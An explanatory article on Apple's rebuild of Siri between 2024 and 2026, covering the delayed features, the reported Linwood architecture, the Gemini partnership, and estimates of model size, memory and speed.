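# Linwood and the Apple Foundation Models behind the 2026 rebuild of Siri

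## What did Apple promise for Siri, and what must a reader know to follow the rebuild?

Siri is the voice assistant that Apple builds into its phones, computers, watches and earphones. Between 2024 and 2026 Apple rebuilt it around large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In January 2026 Apple and Google said in a joint statement (Google, 2026) that the next generation of Apple Foundation Models, Apple's own family of AI models, would build on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. A month later Gurman (2026), in *Apple’s latest attempt to launch new Siri hit snags*, reported for Bloomberg that the new assistant used an entirely new architecture called Linwood and that its release was slipping again. Apple (2026) presented the assistant as Siri AI on 8 June 2026. Apple released it to the public on 14 September with iOS 27, that year's iPhone software (Engadget,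 *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14*, 2026).

### The three abilities of June 2024

Apple had first shown this kind of Siri two years earlier, on 10 June 2024, at its annual developer conference. It was part of Apple Intelligence, the company's name for the AI features in its operating systems. Apple (2024) promised that Siri would be able to use the user's personal data. Someone could say "Play that podcast that Jamie recommended", and Siri would find the episode whether Jamie had mentioned it in a text or an email. Siri would also be able to use what was on the screen. When a friend texted a new address, the user could say "Add this address to his contact card", and Siri would identify both the address and the friend's card. It would also take hundreds of new actions in apps from Apple and other companies, in response to requests such as "Send the photos from the barbecue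 on Saturday to Malia".

Another of Apple's examples, "When is Mom's flight landing?", better shows the difficulty. The Apple blog Daring Fireball analyzed it in *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features* (2025). Siri had long been able to identify "Mom". Now it would also have to find her flight in the user's mail or messages, determine that the question was about this week's trip and not one from 2019, and look up the flight's live status. A mistake at any step could send the user to the airport at the wrong time. If a request takes four steps and each one works 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole request works only about 81% of the time.

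### The postponement of March 2025

Apple delivered some of what it had shown, including typed requests to Siri and a link to ChatGPT. On 7 March 2025 an Apple spokeswoman told Daring Fireball that Siri's ability to use personal context and to act within and across apps would take "longer than we thought", and that Apple expected to release these features "in the coming year". Daring Fireball took this to mean the next annual round of operating systems, which was one round too early. Screen awareness did not arrive in that round either.

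The trouble was reliability. Willison (2025), in *Apple’s Siri Chief Calls AI Delays Ugly and Embarrassing, Promises Fixes*, quotes a Bloomberg report of an internal meeting at which Walker, the head of Siri, told staff that the technology worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time. The figure was leaked, without details of which requests Apple had tested. If it is accurate, between one in five and one in three requests went wrong, which is far too many for an assistant that sends messages on its owner's behalf.

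Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software engineering, gave a similar explanation on the record, telling Ulanoff (2025) in *This is what really happened with Siri and Apple Intelligence* that Apple had two architectures in view. He said the 2024 videos showed the first, which was working at the time, and that Apple expected to release it by December or, failing that, by spring. Engineers then spent months extending it to more apps and improving its search, but it never became good enough. In remarks to staff that iClarified (2026) relayed from Bloomberg, Federighi called the abandoned plan a "hybrid architecture" that merged Siri's existing system with new language models. The replacement was to use a single design for everything Siri did.

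It is less clear how much of the earlier work survived. In June 2025 Federighi denied that Apple had started over and described the first architecture as roughly half of the second. A year later Mike Rockwell, an Apple vice president of engineering, described the first version as an increment on the original Siri and said the team had gone back and "rebuilt Siri from the ground up" (TechRadar, *This is how Apple built 'a Siri that’s profoundly more capable'*, 2026). Rockwell was speaking on the day of a product launch, so Federighi's more grudging account may be the better guide to where the work stood in 2025. The design could also have changed between the two interviews, when Apple brought in Google's models.

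Because of the delay, Apple sought approval in May 2026 for a $250 million settlement with buyers who had not received the promised features, according to TechCabal's *From Siri AI to iOS27* (2026). The settlement covered roughly 36 million iPhones, which works out to about $7 each before any legal costs. When Apple presented Siri AI the following month, it again demonstrated a podcast request, according to Axios' *Apple's Siri AI is both cool and 2 years too late*.

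### From a list of commands to a language model

The older Siri worked from a list of tasks that apps could perform. *Siri*, Apple's design guide for app makers, calls these tasks "intents". Apple defined the common ones in advance and sorted them into domains such as messaging, calling and workouts. The entries in Apple's *System intents* are quite narrow. For instance, an exercise app could let Siri start, pause, resume, end or cancel a workout.

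When a user asked Siri to send a message to Amy, Siri's language software turned the words into the send-message intent, which needed a recipient and a text. If the address book held several Amys, Siri asked which one. The app could ask for confirmation, as it would before a payment, and then it sent the message. Siri could handle many wordings of a request within the domains it supported. For anything else, such as ordering a coffee, the app maker could add a custom intent, but the user had to say one exact phrase to trigger it. The New York Times, in a passage that MacStories quotes, described Siri and its competitors as "command-and-control systems" that understand a finite list of requests. John Burkey, a former Apple engineer, said there that new capabilities took weeks to add.

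A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible token, meaning a word or piece of a word, is to come next. After "Her flight lands at half past", a good model gives "four" a fair probability and "umbrella" almost none. The program writes a whole answer by adding a token, running again on the longer text, and repeating.

This means nobody has to anticipate how a user will phrase a request to Siri. "Let Mary know I'm running late" and "tell Mary I'll be ten minutes" can both lead the model to write the same instruction, to send Mary a message with a given text. The model can also find a flight number in a chain of emails, a task the old list did not include.

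The instruction reaches an app through an app intent, which describes in a standard form something the app can do. This lets the operating system trigger that action from outside the app. Apps describe their contents in a similar way, as "entities". In the example from Apple's developer documentation, *App Intents*, a music app defines its songs and albums as entities and adds an intent to play them.

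All three abilities from 2024 depend on this framework. In *Build intelligent Siri experiences with App Schemas*, Apple engineer Niemeyer (2026) demonstrated it with a toy messaging app. For personal data, the app adds its messages to an index on the device that Siri can search by meaning, so a request for messages "about movies" finds those that mention film titles. For screen awareness, the app labels each visible message with its entity, so Siri can tell what "forward the last one" refers to. For actions, the app maker connects the app's message-sending code to an Apple template called a schema.

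The new design still relies on a list of supported actions. Siri can carry out an action directly if it fits one of Apple's schemas, which are templates that Apple again groups into domains such as mail, photos and messages. Users can phrase their requests much more freely, but what they can do in a given app still depends on which schemas Apple has written and whether the app's developer has adopted them.

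### The size of a model

Most reporting on the rebuild, and most of Apple's documentation, describes models by their number of parameters. A parameter is a number inside the model whose value comes from training. A formula that estimates the rent of a flat as *a* times its floor area plus *b* has two parameters, *a* and *b*, whose values are chosen to fit the rents of real flats. Language models use the same idea with far more parameters. AFM 3 Core, the smallest model Apple described in June 2026, has 3 billion.

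Training has two main parts. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token in a huge body of text, and after each batch of predictions the training software adjusts the parameters a little to reduce the errors. Apple (2025) pre-trained its previous server model on 14 trillion tokens. Pre-training gives a model broad knowledge but doesn't reliably make it answer questions. If asked for the capital of France, it may well continue with more quiz questions. Post-training teaches it to answer. Developers show it examples of good responses, then have people or software score its attempts, and adjust the parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. For the 2025 models, Apple's annotators gave requests to a system that could use software tools, inspected every tool call and result, and corrected the mistakes. The corrected records became training material. Different companies can carry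 out the two parts, which is relevant to Google's role.

Inference is the use of a trained model, for example to answer someone who asks Siri for the date of the next solar eclipse. The model's parameters don't change during inference. The model runs once for each token it writes, so a 100-token answer takes about 100 runs.

AFM 3 Core is a dense model, which means it uses all of its 3 billion parameters in every one of those runs. A mixture of experts divides much of the model into blocks, called "experts", and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. For example, a model might have 2 billion parameters that always run and eight experts of 1 billion each, of which the router picks two. It has 10 billion parameters in total, but only 4 billion are active for any one token. The total roughly determines how much knowledge the model can store, while the amount of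 calculation depends on the active number. The gap between the two can be very wide. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026), a survey of AI models, lists the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at 671 billion parameters in total and 37 billion active.

An ordinary mixture of experts still has to keep every expert in working memory, including the ones it is not using, because the router may choose different experts for the next token. The space they need depends on how many bits are used to store each parameter. At 16 bits, or two bytes, 3 billion parameters take 6 GB. Quantisation reduces this by rounding each parameter to one of a small set of values, which can be stored in fewer bits. Four bits allow sixteen values, so a parameter of 0.4137 might become 0.4, and 3 billion parameters fit in 1.5 GB.

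| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Size at 16 bits | Size at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | 3 billion | 3 billion | 6 GB | 1.5 GB |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | 20 billion | 1 to 4 billion | 40 GB | 10 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 1,342 GB | about 336 GB |

The sizes are calculated, not measured from files that any company ships. In 2025 Apple went below 4 bits and compressed most of its on-device model to 2 bits per parameter, which allows only four values. It trained the model with the rounding already in place so that the other parameters could adapt. After some repair training, the damage from compression was small: the model's score fell by about 4.6% on a multilingual test of school mathematics and rose by 1.5% on a broad test of knowledge.

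Even so, rounding cannot get the largest models onto a phone. Apple offers AFM 3 Core Advanced, its largest on-device model, only on its better-equipped products, which for iPads and Macs means those with at least 12 GB of memory. At 4 bits per parameter, the model would fill 10 GB and leave very little for the operating system and the user's apps, so Apple keeps most of it in slower flash storage and loads only the parts a request needs. DeepSeek-V3 would need 28 times the 12 GB at 4 bits and 14 times at 2 bits. Loading and running so many parameters would also drain the battery.

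Apple therefore sends the heavier requests to Private Cloud Compute, a server system it introduced with Apple Intelligence in 2024. Apple designed it so that nobody, including Apple, can keep or read the data a user's device sends there.

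## What was Linwood, and why did it miss its March 2026 date?

Linwood was Apple's internal codename for the rebuilt Siri. Nearly everything known about it comes from Mark Gurman's reporting for Bloomberg, and Apple does not appear to have used the name in public. Within six months, Bloomberg applied the name first to a version of Siri running on Apple's own models, then to the Siri planned for spring 2026, and finally to an "architecture" that used Google's technology.

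### Three meanings in six months

In August 2025, Apple engineers were rebuilding Siri around large language models, according to a republished Bloomberg article (Advisor Perspectives, *Apple Plots Expansion Into AI Robots, Home Security and Smart Displays*, 2025). This version, which Apple staff called Linwood or LLM Siri, ran on models from Apple's own Foundation Models team. A competing Apple project, Glenwood, would run Siri on another company's technology, and Apple was testing Anthropic's Claude for it.

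Mike Rockwell oversaw both. He had taken over Siri from John Giannandrea, Apple's AI chief, earlier that year after the hybrid design failed, according to MacRumors' *Why Apple's iOS 26.4 Siri Upgrade Will Be Bigger Than Originally Promised* (2026). Later in August, Bloomberg reported that Apple was building the two versions side by side to see which worked better (quoted in 9to5Mac's *Apple considers Google Gemini to power next-gen Siri, internal AI ‘bake-off’ underway*).

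By September the distinction between the two had become less clear. Another Bloomberg article, also republished by Advisor Perspectives (2025), called Linwood a "technology overhaul" and gave the fullest description of the new Siri from this period. It listed three components: a planner that interprets what the user has said or typed and decides how to respond, a search system that looks through the web or the user's data, and a summarizer that turns the results into an answer.

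9to5Mac's *Apple’s new Siri will secretly use Google Gemini models behind the scenes* gives the example of asking Siri to find the book recommendation from Mom. The planner would have to determine that the answer is probably in the user's messages, not on the web, and set up a search there. The search system would return messages from Mom that mention books, and the summarizer would use them to reply with a title.

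Apple was leaning towards a Google model for the summarizer and had not chosen one for the planner. It intended to keep its own models for searching user data. A single request could therefore pass through models from two companies, so it was no longer very accurate to call Linwood "the version on Apple's models".

On 5 November Bloomberg reported that Google's model would handle both the planner and the summarizer, in a passage that Gruber (2025) quotes. Linwood now meant the new Siri, due with iOS 26.4 in the spring, regardless of who supplied its models. Glenwood had become the name of a project to repair Siri, led by Rockwell and Craig Federighi. Outlets working from the same Bloomberg article described Glenwood differently. iPhone in Canada's *Apple to Pay Google $1 Billion to Make Siri Smarter, Says Report* (2025) described it as the collaboration with Google, and 9to5Mac's *Apple nears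 $1 billion Google deal for custom Gemini model* (2025) described it as the search for an outside supplier. The Decoder wrote that Apple knew the new Siri internally as Glenwood and marketed it "under the codename" Linwood, although codenames are not normally used for marketing.

On 11 February 2026, Gurman described Linwood as an "entirely new architecture" whose software relied on Apple Foundation Models, which were "now incorporating technology" from Google's Gemini team.

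These accounts are easiest to reconcile if Linwood was the name of the software around the model, and Apple kept the name when it changed the model. Bloomberg said in both August and February that Linwood relied on Apple Foundation Models. Between those reports, Apple agreed to build the next generation of those models on Gemini. If so, the contest between Linwood and Glenwood ended in a merger, with Apple putting an outside model into the Siri it had been building for its own. It would also be a mistake to call the 1.2-trillion-parameter model "Linwood", since the name would never have referred to a model. This is inference, though. Apple's employees may have used the name loosely, or Bloomberg's sources may have worked on different teams and meant different things by it.

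"Architecture" also suggests more technical detail than anyone published. The planner, search system and summarizer are jobs that software has to do. The reports did not explain how the three exchanged data, whether the planner called app intents directly, or how much of the old Siri's code remained. Even well-informed readers were unsure what the terms meant. MacStories' *Trying to Make Sense of the Rumored, Gemini-Powered Siri Overhaul* said, "I have no idea what Gurman means by 'planner' and 'complex tasks'," and asked whether the searchable index of personal data that Apple announced in 2024 was still part of the plan.

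### What went wrong in testing

Apple had publicly promised the delayed features for 2026 without giving a more precise date. Internally it had settled on March, with iOS 26.4, and its executives were determined not to let features announced in June 2024 slip past spring 2026. In a January passage quoted by Wccftech, Gurman still expected Apple to demonstrate the new Siri in the second half of February.

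On 11 February, Gurman reported that testing had uncovered new problems and that Apple was now working to spread the features over several releases, possibly including iOS 26.5 in May and iOS 27 in September. Apple had told engineers to use iOS 26.5 to test the new Siri features. Internal copies of that version contained a notice describing some of the improvements and a switch that let employees turn on a "preview" of Siri's access to personal data. Gurman took the switch as a sign that Apple might release the feature with a warning that it was unfinished.

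Siri's ability to use personal data was the feature most likely to slip. Gurman's example was almost the same podcast request that Apple had shown in 2024. The most advanced in-app actions, such as finding, editing and sending an image with a single command, were also late. Two features that Apple had not announced were further along, or at least present in test versions of both iOS 26.4 and 26.5. One was a web search that returned a summary with links. The other, which testers found finicky, generated images with the engine behind Apple's Image Playground app.

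Bloomberg's sources described the problems but did not explain their technical causes, so any account of those causes is an inference from how similar assistants generally work.

The most specific fault was that Siri cut users off when they spoke too quickly. The speech recognition may have fallen behind and lost words, or the software may have judged from the words so far that the request was complete, as with "Send a message to Mary" when the user was about to add what the message should say. Either is more likely than a timer that waits for a fixed length of silence, because fast speakers leave shorter silences and such a timer should cut them off less often than other people. In a conventional design, speech recognition and the decision that the user has finished both happen before the planner receives anything, so a better language model from Google would not have fixed the fault.

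Siri was also slow, particularly with complex requests. Late in 2025 the test versions were so sluggish that people working on Siri thought Apple would have to postpone it by months. The three-part design is a plausible cause, because the search can't start until the planner has decided what to look for. To use invented speeds, if the planner writes 60 tokens at 40 tokens a second and the search takes half a second, the summarizer can start after a tolerable two seconds. If the planner first writes 400 tokens of reasoning about a difficult request, the wait grows to twelve seconds. A busy server or a slow connection would have a similar effect.

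The new Siri sometimes passed requests to ChatGPT that it should have been able to handle itself. The part of the system that decides when to use the ChatGPT link, which Apple had added to the old Siri, may not have accounted for everything the new models could do. Siri may also have switched to ChatGPT when its own answer took more than a few seconds, in which case the slowness partly caused this fault. The handover was useless for personal requests anyway, since ChatGPT has no access to the data on the phone, as heise online's *New Siri not in iOS 26.4 after all?* points out.

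The in-app actions worked in an early form, but not reliably. In the image example, Siri has to choose the right picture, pass it to an editing action with the right settings, and send the edited copy instead of the original. The planner could choose a wrong action or fill in a wrong detail. An app's description of its actions could also be poor, and the resulting error would look to a tester like Siri's mistake.

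The remaining complaint, that Siri didn't always process queries properly, is too vague to trace to a particular cause. A misheard word, a bad plan or a search that returned the wrong message could each explain it.

Gurman did suggest that Apple's strict privacy policy delayed the personal-data features. At a staff meeting the week before, Federighi had said that the industry's standard practice was to send a user's question to a server where the company logs it and trains on it. Apple instead trains on licensed material and on synthetic data, which software generates to resemble real data. Federighi presented this as a strength, and it was Gurman who linked it to the delay. The link makes sense, because engineers who can't read customers' failed requests will be slower to learn why those requests fail, and a synthetic inbox is probably tidier than a real one.

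None of these accounts includes a failure rate to compare with the one leaked for the earlier version, so it is impossible to say whether the new architecture was already more reliable than the old one.

Bloomberg also did not explain why the faults were still there a month before the deadline. One plausible reason is that Apple chose the model late. In September 2025, six months before the target date, it had not decided whose model would do the planning, and in November it was still finalizing its agreement with Google. Engineers tune a planner's instructions, and the format in which it calls apps, to a particular model, and they have to repeat much of that work when the model changes. However, Google had already delivered a model by September and the two companies were fine-tuning it together, so Apple had at least five months with some version of it. The late choice probably accounts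 for part of the delay, but it doesn't explain why Siri interrupted speakers.

### Apple's reply, and how far to trust the report

Apple declined to comment to Bloomberg. The next day its shares fell 5% in their worst day since April. Apple told CNBC that day that the new Siri was "still on track to launch in 2026". MacDailyNews' *Apple says new LLM Siri is still on track to launch* (2026) quotes the CNBC story, which also attributed the fall to regulators' scrutiny of Apple's news app.

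Apple's answer did not contradict Bloomberg's account. 9to5Mac's *Apple says it is still on track to launch new Siri* observed that Apple had only repeated its existing public promise and had neither confirmed nor denied that the work was behind schedule internally. T3's *Gemini-powered Siri "still on track" for 2026 release* added that it was unclear which Siri Apple meant, because reports had described one upgrade for the spring and a bigger one for the autumn. Apple kept its promise when it released Siri AI in September, though any release date in 2026 would have met it.

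Many outlets quickly repeated the story, which made it look better confirmed than it was. MacRumors' *New Siri Runs Into Problems, Features Could Be Pushed to iOS 26.5* (2026), heise online and eWeek's *New Siri Delayed Again as Apple Preps Broader AI Changes* (2026) all credited Bloomberg and added no sources of their own. Some details also changed. Gurman had written that Siri sometimes used ChatGPT instead of "Apple's own technology". MacRumors described that technology as the Gemini-powered technology from the deal with Google, and heise online changed "architecture" to "platform". The account of what Linwood was and how it failed rests, in effect, on one reporter and an unknown number of unnamed people.

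Gurman's record on this subject is good but not perfect. He reported the agreement with Google before the companies confirmed it, and the new Siri did miss iOS 26.4. But in his November article he expected Apple and Google to keep their arrangement quiet, and two months later they announced it in a joint statement.

Some claims in the February report are also more reliable than others. Anyone with a test copy of iOS 26.5 could see the notice and the "preview" switch, so a source is unlikely to have got those wrong. "Entirely new architecture" is a label that could have come from an engineer, a manager or the reporter. The forecast allowed for some features in March and others in May or September, so it could hardly have been wrong.

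### Campo, and what Apple released in the spring

On 21 January 2026, Bloomberg reported that the bigger autumn upgrade was codenamed "Campos" and was a chatbot that would replace the existing Siri interface. In February it wrote "Campo" without explaining the change. Users would summon the chatbot as they already summoned Siri, by saying its name or holding a button. The reports described several differences from the spring release, most of them in passages quoted in Daring Fireball's *Gurman Scoops ‘Campos’, Apple’s Codename for a Chatbot-Based Siri* (2026).

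| | Siri planned for iOS 26.4 | Campo, planned for iOS 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | The existing Siri interface | A chatbot for speech and typing, with a separate app in testing |
| Main additions | The features promised in 2024 and better web search | Long conversations and control of features across the operating system |
| Model | Apple Foundation Models version 10 | The more capable version 11 |
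| Servers | Apple's own | Google's, still under discussion in January |
| Planned unveiling | February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Planned release | March or April 2026 | September 2026 |

Campo was a reversal for Apple. In June 2025 Federighi had said the company didn't want to send people "off into some chat experience in order to get things done". Daring Fireball welcomed the change because users could never go back to a useful answer from Siri, the way people do every day with ChatGPT.

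It is unclear how Campo related to Linwood. The February report used the name Linwood for the delayed spring Siri and described Campo separately, as a "fully overhauled Siri". It also mentioned plans to use "the new Siri engine" in Apple's Mail, Calendar and Safari apps, but did not identify the engine. Campo could have been a new interface and a stronger model on top of Linwood, or a second system.

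Apple never held the February unveiling, and it released iOS 26.4 on 24 March without the new Siri. Siri therefore still lacked the abilities Apple had promised in 2024. According to MacRumors, the update's additions included support for other companies' voice-based chatbot apps in CarPlay, which puts iPhone apps on a car's screen.

The May update didn't bring them either. On 28 May, Bloomberg's *Apple’s iOS 27 Siri Overhaul and AI Features Previewed in Images* (2026) described the overhaul as the upcoming centerpiece of the next round of operating systems. The "preview" switch that employees had seen in iOS 26.5 therefore seems not to have been released to the public. A commentator in *Gemini-Powered Siri Features Delayed* (2026) had anticipated this in February, reasoning that features in poor shape that month were unlikely to be ready for iOS 26.4, and that any later release would come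 too close to the June conference, where Apple would want to talk about iOS 27.

### Is Linwood inside Siri AI?

Apple had merged the spring release into the autumn one, so the Siri AI that Rockwell presented on 8 June included the features planned for both. Fortune (2026) reported that it brought the improvements Apple had first promised in 2024. It could also hold longer conversations, and it had its own app, as the Campo reports had predicted.

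The evidence that Siri AI kept Linwood's code is only indirect. The same executive ran Linwood in 2025 and introduced Siri AI in 2026. The descriptions also match. Federighi told staff in August 2025 that Apple had carried out an "end-to-end revamp" of Siri, and Rockwell said at the launch that the team had rebuilt it from the ground up. The timing may be the best evidence. Apple unveiled Siri AI less than four months after the report of Linwood's faults, which is very little time to design a replacement and get it ready to show.

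However, Bloomberg had described Campo as a project with its own interface, a stronger model and possibly different servers, and Apple had been working on it since January at the latest. Apple could have made those changes and kept the planner and search system underneath, or it could have replaced them too. On balance, it seems likely that much of Linwood survived, but it seems that no Apple engineer has confirmed this on the record and that the name hasn't turned up in the released software.

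## What was the 1.2-trillion-parameter model?

The model was a custom version of Google's Gemini that Apple planned to use in a spring 2026 version of Siri, which it never released. Bloomberg reported the model's size in November 2025 and again in January 2026, citing unnamed sources both times. Apple and Google later confirmed their partnership, but not the model's size. Some articles also give this figure for Siri AI, the assistant Apple did release, but the figure is probably out of date for that assistant.

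### Where the number came from

Bloomberg first published the 1.2-trillion-parameter figure on 5 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Apple Nears Deal to Pay Google $1 Billion a Year* (2025), which carries the opening of that article, describes an "ultrapowerful" Google model of this size that would help run the new Siri. Apple would pay about $1 billion a year for it. The sources were anonymous because the talks were private, and the companies had not yet completed the agreement. Reuters' *Apple to use Google's AI model to run new Siri* credited Bloomberg for the number, so it isn't a second source. Neither Apple nor Google's parent company, Alphabet, immediately responded to Reuters.

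Bloomberg put the model Apple was then using for the cloud-based part of Apple Intelligence at 150 billion parameters, an eighth of the Google model's size. MacStories pointed out that this number is unofficial too. It goes back at least to June 2025, when Bloomberg reported that Apple was testing models of 3, 7, 33 and 150 billion parameters, according to MacRumors' *Apple's ChatGPT Rival Moves Forward, But Siri's Future Still Uncertain*. The largest came close to recent versions of ChatGPT in Apple's internal tests, although there were still concerns that it made things up. Apple (2025) said its on-device model had about 3 billion parameters, but described its server model only as a mixture of experts with a new design.

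A model with eight times the parameters isn't necessarily eight times better. Training and design also matter, according to MacRumors' *Apple's New Siri Will Be Powered By Google Gemini* (2025). It was also hard to compare the model's size with that of the best models of the time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had stopped publishing the sizes of their leading models, and outside guesses ranged from under a trillion parameters to several trillion, according to 9to5Mac's *Here’s how the Gemini-powered Siri will likely work under the hood*.

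In a passage that 9to5Mac quotes, the November article also reports that Apple's own team was working on a cloud model with 1 trillion parameters and hoped to have it ready for consumer products as early as 2026. This model is easy to confuse with Google's because the two are similar in size. Apple's managers saw Gemini as a temporary solution and wanted to replace it eventually with an in-house model.

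### What the model was supposed to do

Google's model would do the planning and summarizing when a user asks Siri a question such as "If I leave straight from the dentist, will I get to the airport before Mom lands?" Apple's own models would continue to run some other features.

No single app can answer that. The planner has to identify the four facts Siri needs: when the appointment ends, which flight Mom is on, when it lands, and how long the drive takes. It then has to choose where to look for each one, such as the calendar, the user's messages, a flight tracker, or a maps app. The order also matters, because Siri can't check the flight's status until it has found the flight number.

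Say the appointment ends at 3:30, the drive takes 45 minutes and the flight lands at 4:40. The summarizer receives these results and the question, and writes, "Yes, you should get there at about 4:15, 25 minutes before she lands." It has to do a little arithmetic and leave out details the user doesn't need, such as the flight number.

A large model makes sense for both jobs, since users can combine requests in ways no engineer has anticipated. A much smaller model can handle a narrower task, such as finding messages that mention a flight. MacStories argued that the size also suited a Siri that answered general questions, because such a model would have a lot of built-in knowledge and could use Google's search for the rest.

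In September, Apple planned to use its own models to search personal data. But the summarizer in this example reads what the search found in the user's messages, so a Google model would still process private information. Under the November plan, that model would run on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's own servers, and Google would not receive the data.

Wccftech's *Apple Will Use A 1.2 Trillion-Parameter, Very Expensive AI Model From Google* took the summarizer to include Apple's summaries of notifications and web pages, which would give Google's model a much larger role. Bloomberg referred to "Siri's summarizer and planner functions", which supports the narrower reading.

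### Version 10 and version 11

On 25 January 2026, Bloomberg reported that Apple called the technology for iOS 26.4 "Apple Foundation Models version 10", a name that made it seem entirely homegrown. According to Bloomberg, the model had roughly 1.2 trillion parameters and ran on Private Cloud Compute. Parekh quotes the passage at length in *AI*.

This was almost certainly the model from the November report, since the size, location and planned release all match. The second report added some confidence because it came after the companies had announced their partnership and included the internal label. But it was another Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, and the companies' joint statement had given no technical details. eWeek's *Apple’s Google-Powered Siri Overhaul Set for February Debut* (2026), AppleInsider's *New Siri expected to finally debut in iOS 26.4 beta shortly* and *Apple’s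 Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* all relayed the figure from Bloomberg, though the last warned that the companies had not confirmed many of the details.

A stronger model, version 11, was meant for the chatbot-style Siri in iOS 27. Bloomberg expected it to compete with Gemini 3, then Google's newest generation, and to be "significantly more capable" than version 10, but didn't give its size. Apple and Google were discussing whether to run version 11 in Google's data centers, on Google's AI chips, to make Siri faster and more accurate.

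If only version 10's successor was expected to match Gemini 3, version 10 itself probably came from an older or weaker Gemini model. Bloomberg did not say which one.

Bloomberg's next major report, on 11 February, used the name Linwood for the architecture of the delayed Siri. Gurman gave no parameter count in it, but he wrote that a "more advanced custom Gemini model" would power the iOS 27 version.

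The figure appears in AI Scroll's *Apple's Gemini-Powered Siri Nears Launch* (2026), which cites the February report. The article adds that on-device models of 3 to 7 billion parameters handle about 60% of routine tasks and that harder requests go to a "Deep Intelligence Layer" containing the 1.2-trillion-parameter model. It gives no source for the 60% figure or the layer's name, and neither appears in Bloomberg's report. The article's headline values the partnership at $1.5 billion, while Bloomberg had reported about $1 billion a year. The article is good evidence only that the original number spread.

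### How many servers it would need

A model of this size is awkward to run on Apple's servers. At 16 bits per parameter, 1.2 trillion parameters take up 2,400 GB. Rounding them to 8 bits reduces that to 1,200 GB, and rounding to 4 bits reduces it to 600 GB.

The press believes that Apple's servers use the M2 Ultra, a chip Apple designed for its desktop Macs, which supports at most 192 GB of memory. On that assumption, the parameters alone would need at least this many machines:

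| Bits per parameter | Google's model (1.2 trillion) | Machines | Apple's earlier model (150 billion) | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,400 GB | 13 | 300 GB | 2 |
| 8 | 1,200 GB | 7 | 150 GB | 1 |
| 4 | 600 GB | 4 | 75 GB | 1 |

The real numbers would be higher because each machine also needs memory for its operating system and for the data a model stores about each conversation while generating text. Thirteen machines would have only about 7 GB each left for this, while four machines running the 4-bit version would have 42 GB each.

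The table shows that one machine could hold Apple's earlier model at 8 bits or fewer, while the Google model, which is eight times as large, would need several machines working together on every answer. A language model calculates in layers, one after another, so the simplest arrangement would put the first quarter of the layers on one machine, the next quarter on a second, and so on. For every token, each machine would pass its results to the next, and the last would send the new token back to the first. The machines could work on several users' requests at once, like stations on an assembly line, but this wouldn't speed up any single user's answer.

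Apple could have done this, so the arithmetic doesn't contradict Bloomberg's report that version 10 ran on Apple's servers, though it makes the arrangement look expensive. Gizchina's *Apple's Siri Overhaul for iOS 27 Relies on Google Gemini* (May 2026) similarly reported that Private Cloud Compute could not "efficiently" host the full trillion-parameter Gemini model. According to Bloomberg's January report, Apple planned to install more powerful servers of its own, but not until 2027.

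### Why the missing number matters more for speed

None of these reports gave the number of active parameters, the ones the model uses for each token. That number affects a user's waiting time much more than the total parameter count does.

The custom model was very likely a mixture of experts. MacStories noted that Google's Gemini 2.5 models used that design and argued that a model this large would be too slow and too costly without it. But 9to5Mac cautioned that nobody had reported the architecture of Apple's version. It gave a hypothetical example in which the model has 32 experts and uses two to four for each token, which would mean roughly 75 to 150 billion active parameters.

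The number could also be much lower. Kimi K2, a Chinese model with 1 trillion parameters, has 384 experts and uses eight of them per token, which makes 32 billion parameters active. At the same proportion, Google's model would use about 38 billion.

The table shows how much this matters by comparing three hypothetical models, each with 1.2 trillion parameters stored at 4 bits. Each model needs 600 GB of memory. When a model writes for one user, its speed depends mainly on how quickly the chip can read the active parameters from memory, because the chip has to read them again for every token. The M2 Ultra can read up to 800 GB per second. The last column shows how long each model would take to write a 60-token plan for Siri.

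| Active parameters | Data read per token | Tokens per second, at most | Time for a 60-token plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 billion | 20 GB | 40 | 1.5 seconds |
| 150 billion | 75 GB | 11 | 5.6 seconds |
| 1.2 trillion (all of them) | 600 GB | 1.3 | 45 seconds |

These are best cases for the simple arrangement, in which the machines take turns. Engineers could instead split every layer across the machines so that they read in parallel, but the machines would then have to exchange data far more often. Either way, the first model would be much faster than the other two. It would feel reasonably quick, while the second would be frustratingly slow and the third too slow to be useful for a voice assistant. This is another reason to think the real model was a mixture of experts.

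So the reported size can't explain why the test versions of Siri were slow, or show that the new model was slower than Apple's 150-billion-parameter one. That model was also a mixture of experts, and its number of active parameters is unknown too.

### Does Siri AI run on this model?

After Apple presented Siri AI in June 2026, The Next Web's *Apple rebuilt Siri on Google’s AI and Nvidia’s chips* (2026) reported that the assistant ran on a custom 1.2-trillion-parameter model in Google's data centers. It gave no source for the size.

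Apple's account doesn't support the claim. Apple introduced five models under the name AFM 3 and gave sizes only for the two that run on devices. It hasn't published a size for AFM 3 Cloud Pro, its most capable server model and the one that runs in Google's data centers. The article's wording is also too broad, because not every request reaches that model. The Next Web itself explained that simple requests stay on the device and moderately difficult ones go to Apple's servers.

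The number was most likely left over from the earlier plan. Bloomberg had given it for version 10, which ran on Apple's servers and was meant for iOS 26.4. Apple was considering running a different model, version 11, at Google. The Next Web's description therefore combines the size of one model with the location of the other. Apple's public names don't show whether this is right, because Apple calls the 2026 models its third generation and doesn't use the numbers 10 or 11.

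Wccftech's *Apple Removes The Fog* suggested that Apple had licensed the 1.2-trillion-parameter model only for distillation, which means training another model to imitate it. Google's model would then never have answered users' requests. This has some support from Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, who called the new models "distillation-based, not a wholesale adoption of Gemini", according to *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* (2026). But "only" seems too strong, because Bloomberg had said in January that the 1.2-trillion-parameter model itself was to run the spring Siri. Apple may have planned to use it directly at first and then turned to distillation for the autumn release.

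The Next Web could still be right about the size, because a more capable model doesn't have to be larger. Version 11 might have kept the 1.2 trillion parameters and improved through better training. In late May, The Information reported that some Siri requests would run in Google's data centers on a licensed version of Gemini (Mendes, 2026, *Report details Apple’s plan to use Nvidia chips for the Gemini-powered Siri*). That would be consistent with a very large model, but it is hard to reconcile with Subramanya's remark unless "licensed version" loosely described a model that Apple had trained further.

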